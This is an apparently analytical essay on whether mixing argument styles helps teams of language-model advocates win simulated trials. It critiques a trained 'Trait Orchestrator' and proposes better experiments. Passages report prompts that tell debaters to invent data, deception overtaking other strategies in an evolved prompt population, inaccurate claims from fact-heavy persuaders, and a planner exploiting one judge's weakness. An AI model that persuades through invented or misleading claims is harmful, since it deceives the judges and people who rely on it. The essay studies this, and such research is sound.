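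An explanation can mislead a judge for reasons other than its rhetoric. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 ways of writing a misleading explanation for judges that work with both images and text. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each kind contained. They agreed closely, but their ratings barely correlated with how much the explanations misled the judges (0.04 at most). If the same is true in the courtroom, a plausible invented fact could help an advocate more than any change of tone.

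### Would people reach the same verdicts?

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same party, and the graduates chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other ranked Claude Sonnet last. Two people are too few to represent human judges, but the result fits the weak agreement between people and models that Chen and colleagues found on Reddit.

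People and models can also react differently to the same words. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), judges compared recordings of the same speaker delivering the same content with different emotions. On average, model judges preferred a happy delivery to a neutral one 53% of the time, compared with 41% for human listeners. A charismatic tone might therefore persuade a model but put off a person.

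A larger experiment used human debaters as well as human judges. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates about British politics among 13 computer science students and nine systems running on GPT-4o, Grok 3 or Mistral Medium. Members of the public read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements. All nine systems ranked above all 13 students. The students were not experienced debaters, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can also beat experts.

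Robinson and colleagues also ranked the debaters by who won under formal rules, in which a debater loses by conceding the opponent's claim or withdrawing its own. A student came first, and students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its table lists five). The two rankings put 38% of debater pairs in the opposite order.

Each model took part in three forms: as a single agent, as a group of agents that divided the work, and as the same group with access to a database of political arguments. In the groups, one agent worked out which replies the rules allowed, others drafted sentences, and another picked the most persuasive. The scores below run from 0 for the weakest of the 22 debaters to 1 for the strongest:

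| Model and measure | Single agent | Group | Group with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, public | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, formal rules | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3, public | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grok 3, formal rules | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium, public | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Mistral Medium, formal rules | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Groups with a database were more persuasive to the public than the single agent. Robinson and colleagues write that groups were consistently more persuasive, but GPT-4o without a database did worse as a group. Under the formal rules, all three groups with a database did worse than the single agent. So whether the same change to a team looks like an improvement can depend on who decides the winner.

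No independent judge applied the formal rules. The outcome depended on whether a model judged that it had conceded, so a model that rarely conceded could rank highly without arguing well. This makes it harder to read the result as a contest between style and logic, as Robinson and colleagues largely do. They acknowledge the problem with judging, and also that all the debates were on one topic and that they did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

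Hackenburg and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about style itself, because they assigned styles at random. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Each model tried to move the person towards a given position, using one of eight strategies. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

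Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, more than with any other strategy. Some strategies did significantly worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

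This supports Siedler's strongest finding, since the fact-heavy strategy resembles his quantitative trait and worked on people as well as on models. It offers less support for mixed teams, which give most of their speeches to other styles. The experiment doesn't rule out a gain from combining styles, particularly since nobody argued the other side, and an opponent might have exposed weak evidence.

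The facts were often wrong, too. With the fact-heavy instruction, fact-checks rated 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Siedler's quantitative advocates could easily make errors for the same reason.

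Each person in that study spoke to one model, but in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. All the groups heard the same prepared arguments in the same order, and only the number of agents presenting them changed. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

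When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved participants' opinions 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away. Five agents were no more persuasive than three. The difference between one agent and three fits the idea that listeners treat several speakers as separate sources, even though these participants knew they were talking to AI agents. Participants in the larger groups also reported more pressure to agree, which may not affect a model acting as judge in the same way.

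The evidence is not strong. Song and colleagues looked for a change in four overlapping sets of results, one for each of the two topics, one for agreement and one for disagreement. They found a change for one topic and for disagreement, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03, but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. If the effect is real, three speakers can persuade a person better than one without adding any new arguments. A mixed team could then beat a lone advocate before a human judge just because it has more voices.

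## Can a system learn which team to send?

If the best team depends on the case, the judge and the opponent, a program that picks a new team for each trial could beat any fixed team. Siedler trained such a program, the Trait Orchestrator, and reports that the defence teams it picked did better than the best fixed teams, but the baselines he published don't support that comparison. Other studies show that language models can learn to persuade better, but the models in those studies don't choose teams of advocates.

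### How the Trait Orchestrator works

The orchestrator is a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and it works only for the defence. Each training episode is one complete trial:

1. The program gives the prosecution three traits, drawn at random from the usual nine.
2. The orchestrator reads those traits and the case file.
3. It writes three different traits, one for each defender. It can invent new ones.
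4. Both teams, running on DeepSeek-R1, argue the case, and the judge gives a verdict.
5. The orchestrator receives a reward equal to the judge's confidence, positive for an acquittal and negative for a conviction.

An acquittal with a confidence of 0.65, as in the assault trial that Siedler prints, would earn +0.65, and a conviction with the same confidence −0.65.

The training method, REINFORCE, makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. If $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, $R$ for the reward and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

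$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{traits} \mid \text{case, prosecution}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model writes those traits. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which the weights must move to make the traits more likely.

Suppose the model chooses between teams A and B and starts with an equal preference for each. It sends A and wins with a confidence of 0.65. With a step size of 0.5, A's score rises by 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.16, where the last 0.5 is the probability that the model would have chosen B. B's score falls by the same amount. The chance of sending A next time rises from 50% to 58%.

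The update would be the same if A had won only because the case was easy. Such accidents should cancel out over many trials, but Siedler trained the orchestrator for just 500 episodes. Ten cases and 84 possible prosecution teams make 840 combinations, so training cannot have covered them all. To adapt to a particular opponent, the orchestrator would have to generalise from similar ones.

He tried three learning rates and kept the best. He doesn't mention setting any cases aside for testing, so he may have trained the orchestrator on the same ten cases he used to evaluate it.

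### A gain of 3.6 percentage points

These are the results that Siedler reports:

| Method | Average defence rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed choice, two traits | 1885.3 | 37.5% |
| Best fixed choice, three traits | 1869.1 | 36.2% |
| Trait Orchestrator | 1912.4 | 41.1% |

He adds that the orchestrator's traits did better than the fixed baselines in 62% of "matched evaluations".

The rating of 1885.3 is the Gemini average across single advocates and teams, not the rating of any one fixed choice. The rating for teams alone is 1923.4, which is 11 points above the orchestrator's. The 37.5% win rate comes only from quantitative defenders in those teams, so the rating and the win rate in this row cover different groups.

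The orchestrator also trained with DeepSeek advocates, and no defence trait in the DeepSeek conditions has a rating above 1599.8. If the orchestrator's rating of 1912.4 comes from DeepSeek trials, the table compares backends, which Siedler's own rule forbids. If it comes from Gemini trials, he tested the orchestrator with a different model from the one it trained with. That would be a harder test, but he doesn't say he ran it.

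The three-trait baseline is even harder to trace because no condition in the appendix has three traits. If "three-trait" means three advocates with one trait each, those teams presumably ran on DeepSeek, where the best defence rating is far below 1869.1.

It is also unclear how an invented trait could reach such a high rating. If it started at 1500 and its teammates and opponents stayed at that rating, it would need 22 wins in a row, all with complete confidence, to pass 1912. But the orchestrator's teams lost most of their trials.

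The win rates are easier to interpret, but Siedler doesn't report how many test trials they come from. With 500 trials for each method, a gap of 3.6 points would be only about 1.2 times its standard error. Each method would need roughly 1,400 trials for a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

The meaning of the 62% figure depends on what a matched evaluation is. Suppose it is two trials of the same case against the same prosecution, one with the orchestrator's team and one with a fixed team. The orchestrator's team could then be the only winner in at most 41.1% of pairs, so the 62% would have to exclude ties, where both teams got the same verdict. With ties excluded, the two win rates would give only 54% if the verdicts were independent. They could give 62% if about 85% of pairs were ties, which might happen if the case mostly decided the outcome. The evaluations could also have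 compared confidence, or averages over several trials.

Siedler also says the training reward settled at a positive level after about 300 episodes. With a win rate of 41.1%, the average reward is positive only if the judge is at least 1.43 times as confident in acquittals as in convictions, for example 0.9 against 0.6. The win rate may have been higher in training, but the reward can also rise without more acquittals, because a conviction reduces it by less when the judge is less confident.

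### Vague traits and favourite traits

Siedler reports that the orchestrator failed in two ways. It sometimes wrote traits such as "smart" or "strong", which give an advocate almost no guidance on how to argue. It also tended to reuse a small set of ideas.

REINFORCE makes the second failure likely. A trait that wins early becomes more common, so it gets more chances to win again, while a better trait that the model rarely writes may never be tested enough to judge it fairly. The reward includes no incentive for variety, and Siedler suggests adding one, along with a filter for vague words.

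An orchestrator that sends nearly the same team to every trial has at best found a good fixed team. That could still be useful, but he set out to test whether the orchestrator could adapt the team to the case and opponent. A simple check is to hide the prosecution's traits from the orchestrator, or supply false ones, and see whether the win rate falls.

The invented traits he quotes are "evidence-weaver", "measured-skeptic" and "calm-analyst". All three sound analytical, and a team of them might be closer to three quantitative advocates than to a mixture of archetypes. He also mentions hybrid styles with some emotional grounding, but doesn't report how often the orchestrator combined different styles. So even a clear win for the orchestrator would not show that mixed teams are better.

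Researchers have also trained orchestrators for cooperative work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Puppeteer, which learns which agent should take the next turn. The agents don't change, so the pool of agents limits what Puppeteer can achieve. The model in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) instead learns to write instructions for larger models, and it outperformed those models on its training problems. Siedler's orchestrator also isn't restricted to a fixed list, but it controls only one trait per defender, and every defender in training was the same model.

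### When the best team depends on the opponent

There may be no best team to find. Suppose that three uniform teams argue with numbers, stories and rules. The numbers team exposes gaps in a good story, the story team makes strict rules look unfair, and the rules team gets doubtful figures thrown out. With invented win rates, and ignoring any advantage of arguing for one side:

| Team | Against numbers | Against stories | Against rules |
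|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Stories | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Rules | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Each team wins 50% of its debates on average, so all three would have about the same Elo rating. But someone who knows which team the opponent will send can win 70% of the time by sending the team that beats it, and the ratings would not reflect this advantage.

Language model judges sometimes have circular preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests for them by having a judge compare the answers of three models in pairs. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even advanced judges such as GPT-4 show significant circularity, and an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompts had limited success. These judges compared chatbot answers, so it is plausible but unproven that judges would also have circular preferences among teams of advocates.

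In Siedler's experiment, the orchestrator is given the prosecution's traits before it chooses a team, while a fixed team stays the same against every opponent. Part of any advantage the orchestrator has could come from this extra information. The prosecution also picks its traits at random and never adapts to what the orchestrator has learned. If the prosecution in the example could choose last, it would win 70% of the time instead.

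When neither side knows what the other will send, the safest plan in the example is to pick one of the three teams at random for each trial. This wins 50% of the time whatever the opponent does. If a side always sends the numbers team, an opponent who notices can respond by sending the rules team. Random selection varies the team between trials and needs only uniform teams, so it is not a reason to mix styles within a team.

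Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, calculated plans of this kind for debates between single agents. On each turn, an agent could appeal to logic, credibility or emotion, and another model scored the debate as 0 or 1. An algorithm then searched for an equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Across 200 generated debates, an agent that switched from no guidance to the algorithm's plan gained 0.106 on average. When both sides followed the plan, an agent could gain only 0.024 by abandoning it.

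Gemp and colleagues also let the list of styles grow. In a game about trading fruit, the agents could at first use a calm, assertive or submissive tone, or no set tone. The program tried new instructions against the current mixture of tones, added the best one it found, and recalculated the equilibrium. It added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". Like the Trait Orchestrator, this method can invent styles, but it also lets the opponent adapt.

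### Keeping a varied population

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateQD, a search method that prevents the narrowing to a few favourites. It starts with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The prompts include instructions to use data, in the rationality family, and to invent it, in the deception family.

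The prompts compete in debates about stories that the judge cannot read. Each pair meets four times, so that each prompt defends both the right and the wrong answer and speaks both first and second. After each tournament, the program removes the worse half of every family, and a language model writes new prompts based on the survivors. This repeats for 20 generations. Because prompts compete for survival only within their own family, a strong family cannot drive out the others.

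Reedi and colleagues compared the evolved prompts with an equal number that a model wrote from examples, without any selection. Excluding a family of deliberately bad prompts, the evolved prompts had an average Elo rating of 544, compared with 412 for the unselected ones. If both sets competed in the same pool, that gap would mean that an average evolved prompt beats an average unselected one about 68% of the time. The evolved prompts were also more varied, with an average distance between them of 0.366, compared with 0.296. But the rules of the search protect variety, so this difference doesn't show that variety helped prompts win.

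In the run described in detail, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. An orchestrator that can invent traits and is rewarded only for winning might also learn to favor deception, especially if the judge cannot check the facts.

Every debater in DebateQD argues alone. Reedi and colleagues leave which styles work well together to future work. Their method could supply good candidates for a team, but someone would still have to test the teams.

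### Training a persuader directly

Reinforcement learning can also change how the persuader itself argues, rather than choose a trait for another model. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to change the opinion of a larger Llama model, which stayed fixed. Over three rounds, the average shift in opinion rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. It also rose for two listeners not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 for a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 for a Qwen model.

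The persuader faced no opponent, so these results give little evidence of how it would perform against one. A better backend also helped much more than training did. DeepSeek-R1, with no special training, moved the Llama listener by 1.27 points.

Learning doesn't always transfer to a new listener. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a small Qwen model to persuade a larger one. Against Phi-4, a listener it had not trained with, its average effect fell from 21.5 to 16.2 points on a 100-point scale. A small Llama model trained the same way improved from 19.2 to 28.6 against Phi-4. An orchestrator that has learned from one judge could do better or worse with another.

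Han and colleagues also tested whether information about the listener helped their persuader, the kind of check that the Trait Orchestrator lacks. They gave the persuader a list of likely objections and a prediction of how strongly the listener held each one. With the listener used in training, the trained model moved opinion by 19.2 points with this information and 14.5 without it. The information did not help the untrained model, which moved opinion by 8.2 points with it and 8.4 without. So a persuader can learn to use information about its audience, but it may need training to do so. The orchestrator, however, receives information about a rival rather than a listener.

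A system also learns little from one verdict per trial, because the verdict doesn't show which speech or which defender made the difference. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded their persuader after every turn. They asked a simulated listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal, and measured the change in its probability of answering yes. The listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of 120 test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best training that used only final outcomes. Questions like these could show which defender had influenced a judge, but the judge would have to follow the whole debate rather than read only the summaries.

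### A prosecutor that plans ahead

A system can also search during the trial, without training. Aryan (2025), in *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test*, had GPT-4o play a prosecutor, a suspect and a judge. One version of the prosecutor just asked questions, while the other simulated ten conversations before each question and chose the one most likely to convince the judge. The version that simulated conversations won 64 of 100 trials and the other won 27, a gap too large to be chance.

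All 200 trials used the same case, in which witnesses had seen the suspect, an ex-boyfriend of the victim. Aryan told the judge to lean towards guilt if the suspect gave vague answers about being seen. A prosecutor that tests its questions in advance could easily discover this and keep asking about the witnesses. Some of the advantage may therefore come from finding a weakness in one judge. The planner also used much more computation, and the defence did not plan.

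Even so, the gap of 37 percentage points is about ten times the gain Siedler reports for the Trait Orchestrator. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the planner achieved its gain with a single advocate, by choosing what to ask, without changing the style.

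## What experiment could show that mixing styles helps?

To show that mixing styles helps, an experiment would have to find a mixed team that wins more often than every uniform team made from its own traits, on cases not used to choose the team. Siedler's courtroom would need fairly modest changes for this test: uniform teams, many more cases and some outside judges.

### Adding the missing teams

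Siedler counted 84 teams because he let each trait appear only once in a team. Allowing repeats adds 72 teams (9 × 8) in which exactly two members share a trait and 9 in which all three do, for a total of 165.

Engineers use the same design to test blends of ingredients. NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of blends of $q$ ingredients when their proportions change in steps of $1/m$. With nine traits and steps of one third, it is

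$$\frac{(q+m-1)!}{m!\,(q-1)!} = \frac{11!}{3!\,8!} = 165.$$

The 72 teams with a repeated trait are worth including because the best mixture may be uneven. In NIST's worked example, yarn made from two plastics has the highest elongation when one makes up about 75% to 80% of the blend. Similarly, a team of two quantitative advocates and one charismatic advocate might do better than a team of three advocates with different styles.

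The experiment also needs a team without traits. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, near-identical personas reduced accuracy the most, so a mixed team might beat uniform teams only because repeating a persona is harmful. If advocates without traits did better than both, there would be no reason to use the mixture.

### Which uniform team should the mixture beat?

For a team with traits $a$, $b$ and $c$, the quantity to estimate is

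$$\Delta = W_{abc} - \max(W_{aaa},\, W_{bbb},\, W_{ccc}),$$

where $W$ is a team's win rate on the same cases, before the same judges and against the same opponents, averaged over both sides. A positive $\Delta$ is complementarity. In the earlier example, where the best uniform team wins 60% and the mixed team 55%, $\Delta$ is −5 points.

Ecologists have made this comparison with plants. Finn, Kirwan and colleagues (2013), in *Ecosystem function enhanced by combining four functional types of plant species*, sowed four species separately and in 11 mixtures at each of 31 sites. The mixtures yielded more than the average single species in over 97% of comparisons, but they beat the best single species at only about 60% of sites, by an average of 7%. The researchers had chosen species that should complement one another, such as grasses and nitrogen-fixing legumes, so mixtures of loosely related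 traits may well do worse.

The choice of comparison matters just as much for teams of language models. In one condition, Pappu and colleagues' teams scored 28.0% on one set of hard questions. That is above their members' average of 17.6%, but below the 47.5% of questions that at least one member answered correctly.

### A regression with pair terms

With 165 teams, each team may have only a few dozen trials, so it helps to analyse them together. A logistic regression does this by predicting the odds of a verdict from the traits on each side. If $p$ is the probability that the defence wins, a suitable model is

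$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = V_{\text{def}} - V_{\text{pros}} + s + c_k + o\,z.$$

Here $s$ is the general advantage of being the defence, and $c_k$ is how far case $k$ favours the defence. The variable $z$ is 1 if the defence speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, and $o$ is the size of the effect of speaking order. The experimenter has to vary the order independently of the side, or $s$ and $o$ can't be separated.

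The strength $V$ of a team depends on the share $x_i$ of its members with each trait:

$$V = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \gamma_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

In a uniform team only one share is above zero, so every product is zero and the team's strength is $\beta_i$. The strength of a team with three different traits is the average of its three $\beta$ values plus one ninth of the sum of its three pair terms. The pair terms therefore measure how much a mixture's strength differs from the average strength of its ingredients. NIST calls a positive term synergistic and a negative one antagonistic.

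A positive pair term does not prove complementarity. If three uniform teams win 60%, 50% and 40% of their debates, their log-odds are 0.41, 0 and −0.41, which average zero. For the mixed team to win 55%, its pair terms must add up to 1.8, even though it still does worse than the best uniform team. To match that team's 60%, they would have to add up to about 3.6. The 1.8 could also come from a judge who focuses more on the strongest speaker. The experimenter therefore still has to calculate $\Delta$ after fitting the model.

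Pair terms can test specific claims. Siedler writes that provocative advocates unsettled their opponents, which let quantitative teammates present evidence unchallenged. If so, the pair term for provocative and quantitative should be positive, and the team should do better when the provocative advocate speaks first. Adding a term for speaking order within the team would test the second prediction.

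*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) used this kind of model, with a term for each human trait, each AI trait and each combination of the two. But nine courtroom traits have 36 pairs, and a regression with so many terms can easily fit noise. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) had this problem when it tested all 32 combinations of five components that can be added to an AI agent. Its regression with pair terms had 16 parameters for 32 observations, and it scored −95.0 on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The model without pair terms scored −120.2. The study also found that one component on its own outperformed all five together.

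A sensible first step is to give all 36 pairs the same value. The model then has one number for the average benefit of variety, which is easier to estimate than 36 separate values. Finn and colleagues found that a model of this type fitted their grassland data better than one with separate pair terms. At the other extreme, NIST's full cubic model would have 165 terms for nine traits, as many as there are teams, so it could fit almost any set of results without explaining them.

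### The best of 84 teams

The best win rate in a larger group of teams tends to be inflated more by luck. Suppose every team argues 84 trials and has a 50% chance of winning each one. Chance alone then gives the observed win rates a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{84}$, or about 5.5 points. On average, the best of 84 such results is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 9 is about 1.5 above it.

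The best mixed team would therefore seem to win about 63% of its trials and the best uniform team about 58%. Comparing them would show a five-point advantage for mixing, even though all the teams were equally good.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. In a real example from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, two identical copies of a model entered in Chatbot Arena scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

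The bias can be large when the test is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. When the systems always used the same 16 questions to choose between versions, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

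The formula for $\Delta$ has a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because it subtracts the best of three uniform results. If the three uniform teams are equally good and each has 84 trials, the best result will overstate that team's quality by about 4.6 points. A mixed team of the same quality, chosen in advance, would then seem worse than the best uniform team.

One way to deal with both biases is to choose a promising mixed team on one set of cases, then test whether it beats each of its three uniform counterparts on another set. Some good mixtures would fail this demanding test by bad luck. But if a team passes, it is hard to argue that the experimenter picked a lucky winner or a weak opponent.

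### More trials or more cases?

Running the same ten cases thousands of times gives a precise estimate of the mixed team's advantage on those cases, but a much less precise one for other cases. Suppose the advantage varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten cases, the average advantage has a standard error of at least $10/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 points, however many trials each case has.

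More generally, suppose that both teams argue $N$ trials each, spread evenly over $K$ cases, and win about half of them. The standard error of the difference between their win rates is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{K} + \frac{0.49}{N}}.$$

| Cases | Trials per team in each case | Trials per team | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
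| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.2 points |

A thousand trials on 100 cases are more informative than ten thousand trials on 10 cases.

The new cases also have to differ in substance. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a mathematics score varies when many of the problems come from the same template. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals did not account for the increase and contained the true score only 51% of the time. A hundred courtroom cases would have the same weakness if a language model wrote them by changing the names and places in ten stories.

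Asking a judge to decide the same trial again adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a model that misjudges an item usually misjudges it again. For the most repetitive model, doubling the number of ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

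The case term in the regression allows a case to favour the defence, but it doesn't solve this problem because it assumes that a team has the same advantage in every case. The analysis should also let that advantage vary between cases, which statisticians call a random slope. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests adding random slopes when an effect may differ between items. It also warns that standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more if an analysis treats related answers as independent.

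### Ratings that depend on order and opponents

Elo ratings are a poor way to report the result because they depend on the order of the matches. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two competitors and reshuffled the results. When the two were almost equally good, the ratings were unstable, especially with a large step size.

In another of their simulations, A was slightly better than B, and both played against a much weaker C. With a step size of 16, B finished 41 points ahead of A under one ordering of the games, but A was 7 points ahead on average over 100 orderings. Siedler's step size is at least 16.

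A Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by estimating the strengths together from all the results. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on scientific questions, uses it for this reason. The regression above is a Bradley–Terry model in which a team's strength depends on its traits.

But even a Bradley–Terry rating depends on who played whom. *CHSM8* (2026) rated chess models first on their games against the engine Stockfish and then on all their games. The paper's own models gained about 115 points in the second rating, while several others lost points. A mixed team could also look good because it happened to meet opponents whose style it beats. The simplest solution is to have every team face the same panel of opponents and to report plain win rates against that panel.

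When the best teams have similar scores, a handful of trials can decide which one comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing fewer than 0.05% of the matches was enough to change the leader in Chatbot Arena. In a tournament of 7,056 trials, that would be at most three trials.

### Controls

Even a reliable difference in win rates could have causes other than a mixture of styles. These controls would rule out the most likely ones:

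| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One agent has all three traits and gives every speech | Does the benefit require several agents? |
| Both sides produce the same amount of text | Did the mixed team win by writing more? |
| Each judge decides every trial twice, with the order swapped | Does the result depend on who comes first? |
| The judges come from other model families | Does the judge merely prefer its own model's usual style? |
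| People judge a sample of the trials | Does the result hold for human judges? |
| The chosen teams argue fresh cases | Was the winning mixture just lucky? |

The single agent is easy to add, because Siedler's single mode already lets an agent have more than one trait. It should come in two versions, one that uses all three traits in every speech and one that uses a different trait in each speech.

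Fixing the length of the text in advance is better than adjusting for it afterwards. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* shows how to calculate ratings that correct for length. But in a courtroom, a style might persuade partly because it leads the advocate to explain more, and the correction would remove that benefit too. With a fixed length, each team has to decide how to use the same space.

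*Beyond Symmetric Agents* is a good example of how to choose judges. Its three main judges took no part in the debates and didn't belong to the same model generation as any debater. The study also used a fourth judge from the same developer as two of the debaters and reported its scores separately, which made it possible to measure favouritism as well as try to avoid it.

Human verdicts are expensive, so it makes sense to collect them for the most promising mixed team and its strongest uniform counterpart. If a different person judges each trial, having an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 400 trials per team. A 5-point difference requires almost 1,600.

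For the final test with model judges, the mixed team and its three counterparts could each argue both sides of 200 new cases against the same five opponents. That is 2,000 trials per team and 8,000 in total, not many more than Siedler ran. If the advantage again varies by 10 points between cases, the standard error of each comparison would be about 1.7 points, so the test would detect a 5-point advantage most of the time.

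The experimenter should publish the chosen team and the planned analysis before running these trials. Hu and Tang did this after an exploratory study in which some systems became worse even though they had no real improvements to find. The pattern did not recur in the registered study.

### Did the advocates use their styles?

Prompting a model to adopt a style may not produce that style. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played all the characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. Half the sessions also had an authoritarian character called the Hegemon, whose role was to oppose the others.

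Two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, could not sustain the Hegemon role. Whenever either one played it, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its first proposals, written before it saw anyone else's, already resembled those of the cooperative characters, so group pressure cannot explain the failure. When the Z-AI model played the Hegemon, it voted against 94% of provisions.

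A researcher who looked only at the labels would have counted all 20 of these sessions as debates with an adversary, although six had none. The same could happen in a courtroom if a model ignores the word "provocative", because a team assigned three traits would then have only two styles. If mixing showed no benefit, the reason might only be that the prompts did not work. The Hegemon even had three texts on authoritarian constitutionalism to draw on, far more help than a single adjective. Still, it may be easier for a model to sound folksy than to oppose a group, and the advocates in Siedler's printed trial do sound folksy.

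*Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) points out that another study reported large gains from a team with five different personalities without checking that the agents displayed them. Researchers could check this in the courtroom experiment by showing speeches to readers who don't know the assigned traits and asking them to pick each speaker's trait from the list of nine. Random guesses would be right 11% of the time. If readers can't tell "methodical" from "pedantic", combining the two adds little variety to a team.

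Ricaud and Galushko used a similar blind check for the topics of their clauses. Two of the researchers independently sorted 100 clauses into 11 themes and agreed on 64 clauses. A language model matched their consensus about as well as they had matched each other. People could therefore label a sample of the courtroom speeches and, if a model's labels agree with theirs, have the model label the rest. They should also label the summaries, since Siedler's judge reads only those.

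The wording of the traits also needs care, because a negative word such as "pedantic" may make the model a bad lawyer. *Not Birds of a Feather* uses neutral personality descriptions, each with one strength and one reservation. "Pedantic" could become "reads the law exactly as written, and may overlook its purpose". Keluskar and colleagues varied the strength of a personality with nine levels of qualifier. If a style persuades, stronger versions should usually have a larger effect, at least until they become a caricature.

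Researchers should fix weak prompts in a pilot, before the main trials. Dropping speeches from the main trials because they don't show the assigned style would bias the comparison, since the most recognisable speeches may also be the best written. The main analysis should include every trial, and a separate one can show how the result changes when the styles are clear.

The constitution study also shows why speaking order should be random. An expert on digital rights supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, while most of the others supplied about 15% each. Ricaud and Galushko think this happened because the expert always made the first proposal. The program ran the characters in alphabetical order by file name, which put the expert first. The expert could also consult documents on digital rights, and it went first in all 40 sessions, so nobody can separate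 the two explanations. In a courtroom with a fixed speaking order, a trait could likewise benefit or suffer from its place in a list.

### What a simulation can and cannot establish

If the experimenter assigns traits at random and keeps everything else the same, the simulation can show that changing the mixture caused a change in the win rate. The finding would apply to the advocates, judges, prompts and kinds of case tested. Other researchers could then change one of these at a time to see how widely the finding holds. They would need models with downloadable weights, which a company cannot withdraw.

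Simulated trials can't show that a mixed legal team would win more often in a real court, no matter how many are run. Real lawyers question witnesses, challenge evidence and answer to a client. Siedler also notes that jurors' preferences differ, while his trials have a single judge. More realistic simulations might suggest which ideas are worth testing, but evidence about real courts has to come from people who work or serve in them.

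The experiment described so far also cannot show whether the better case won, because Siedler's disputes have no correct verdict. A researcher could change this by writing a hidden account of what happened in each case and giving the advocates only part of the evidence. In the assault case, the account would specify who threw the first punch and why. The researcher could then count correct verdicts separately from wins.

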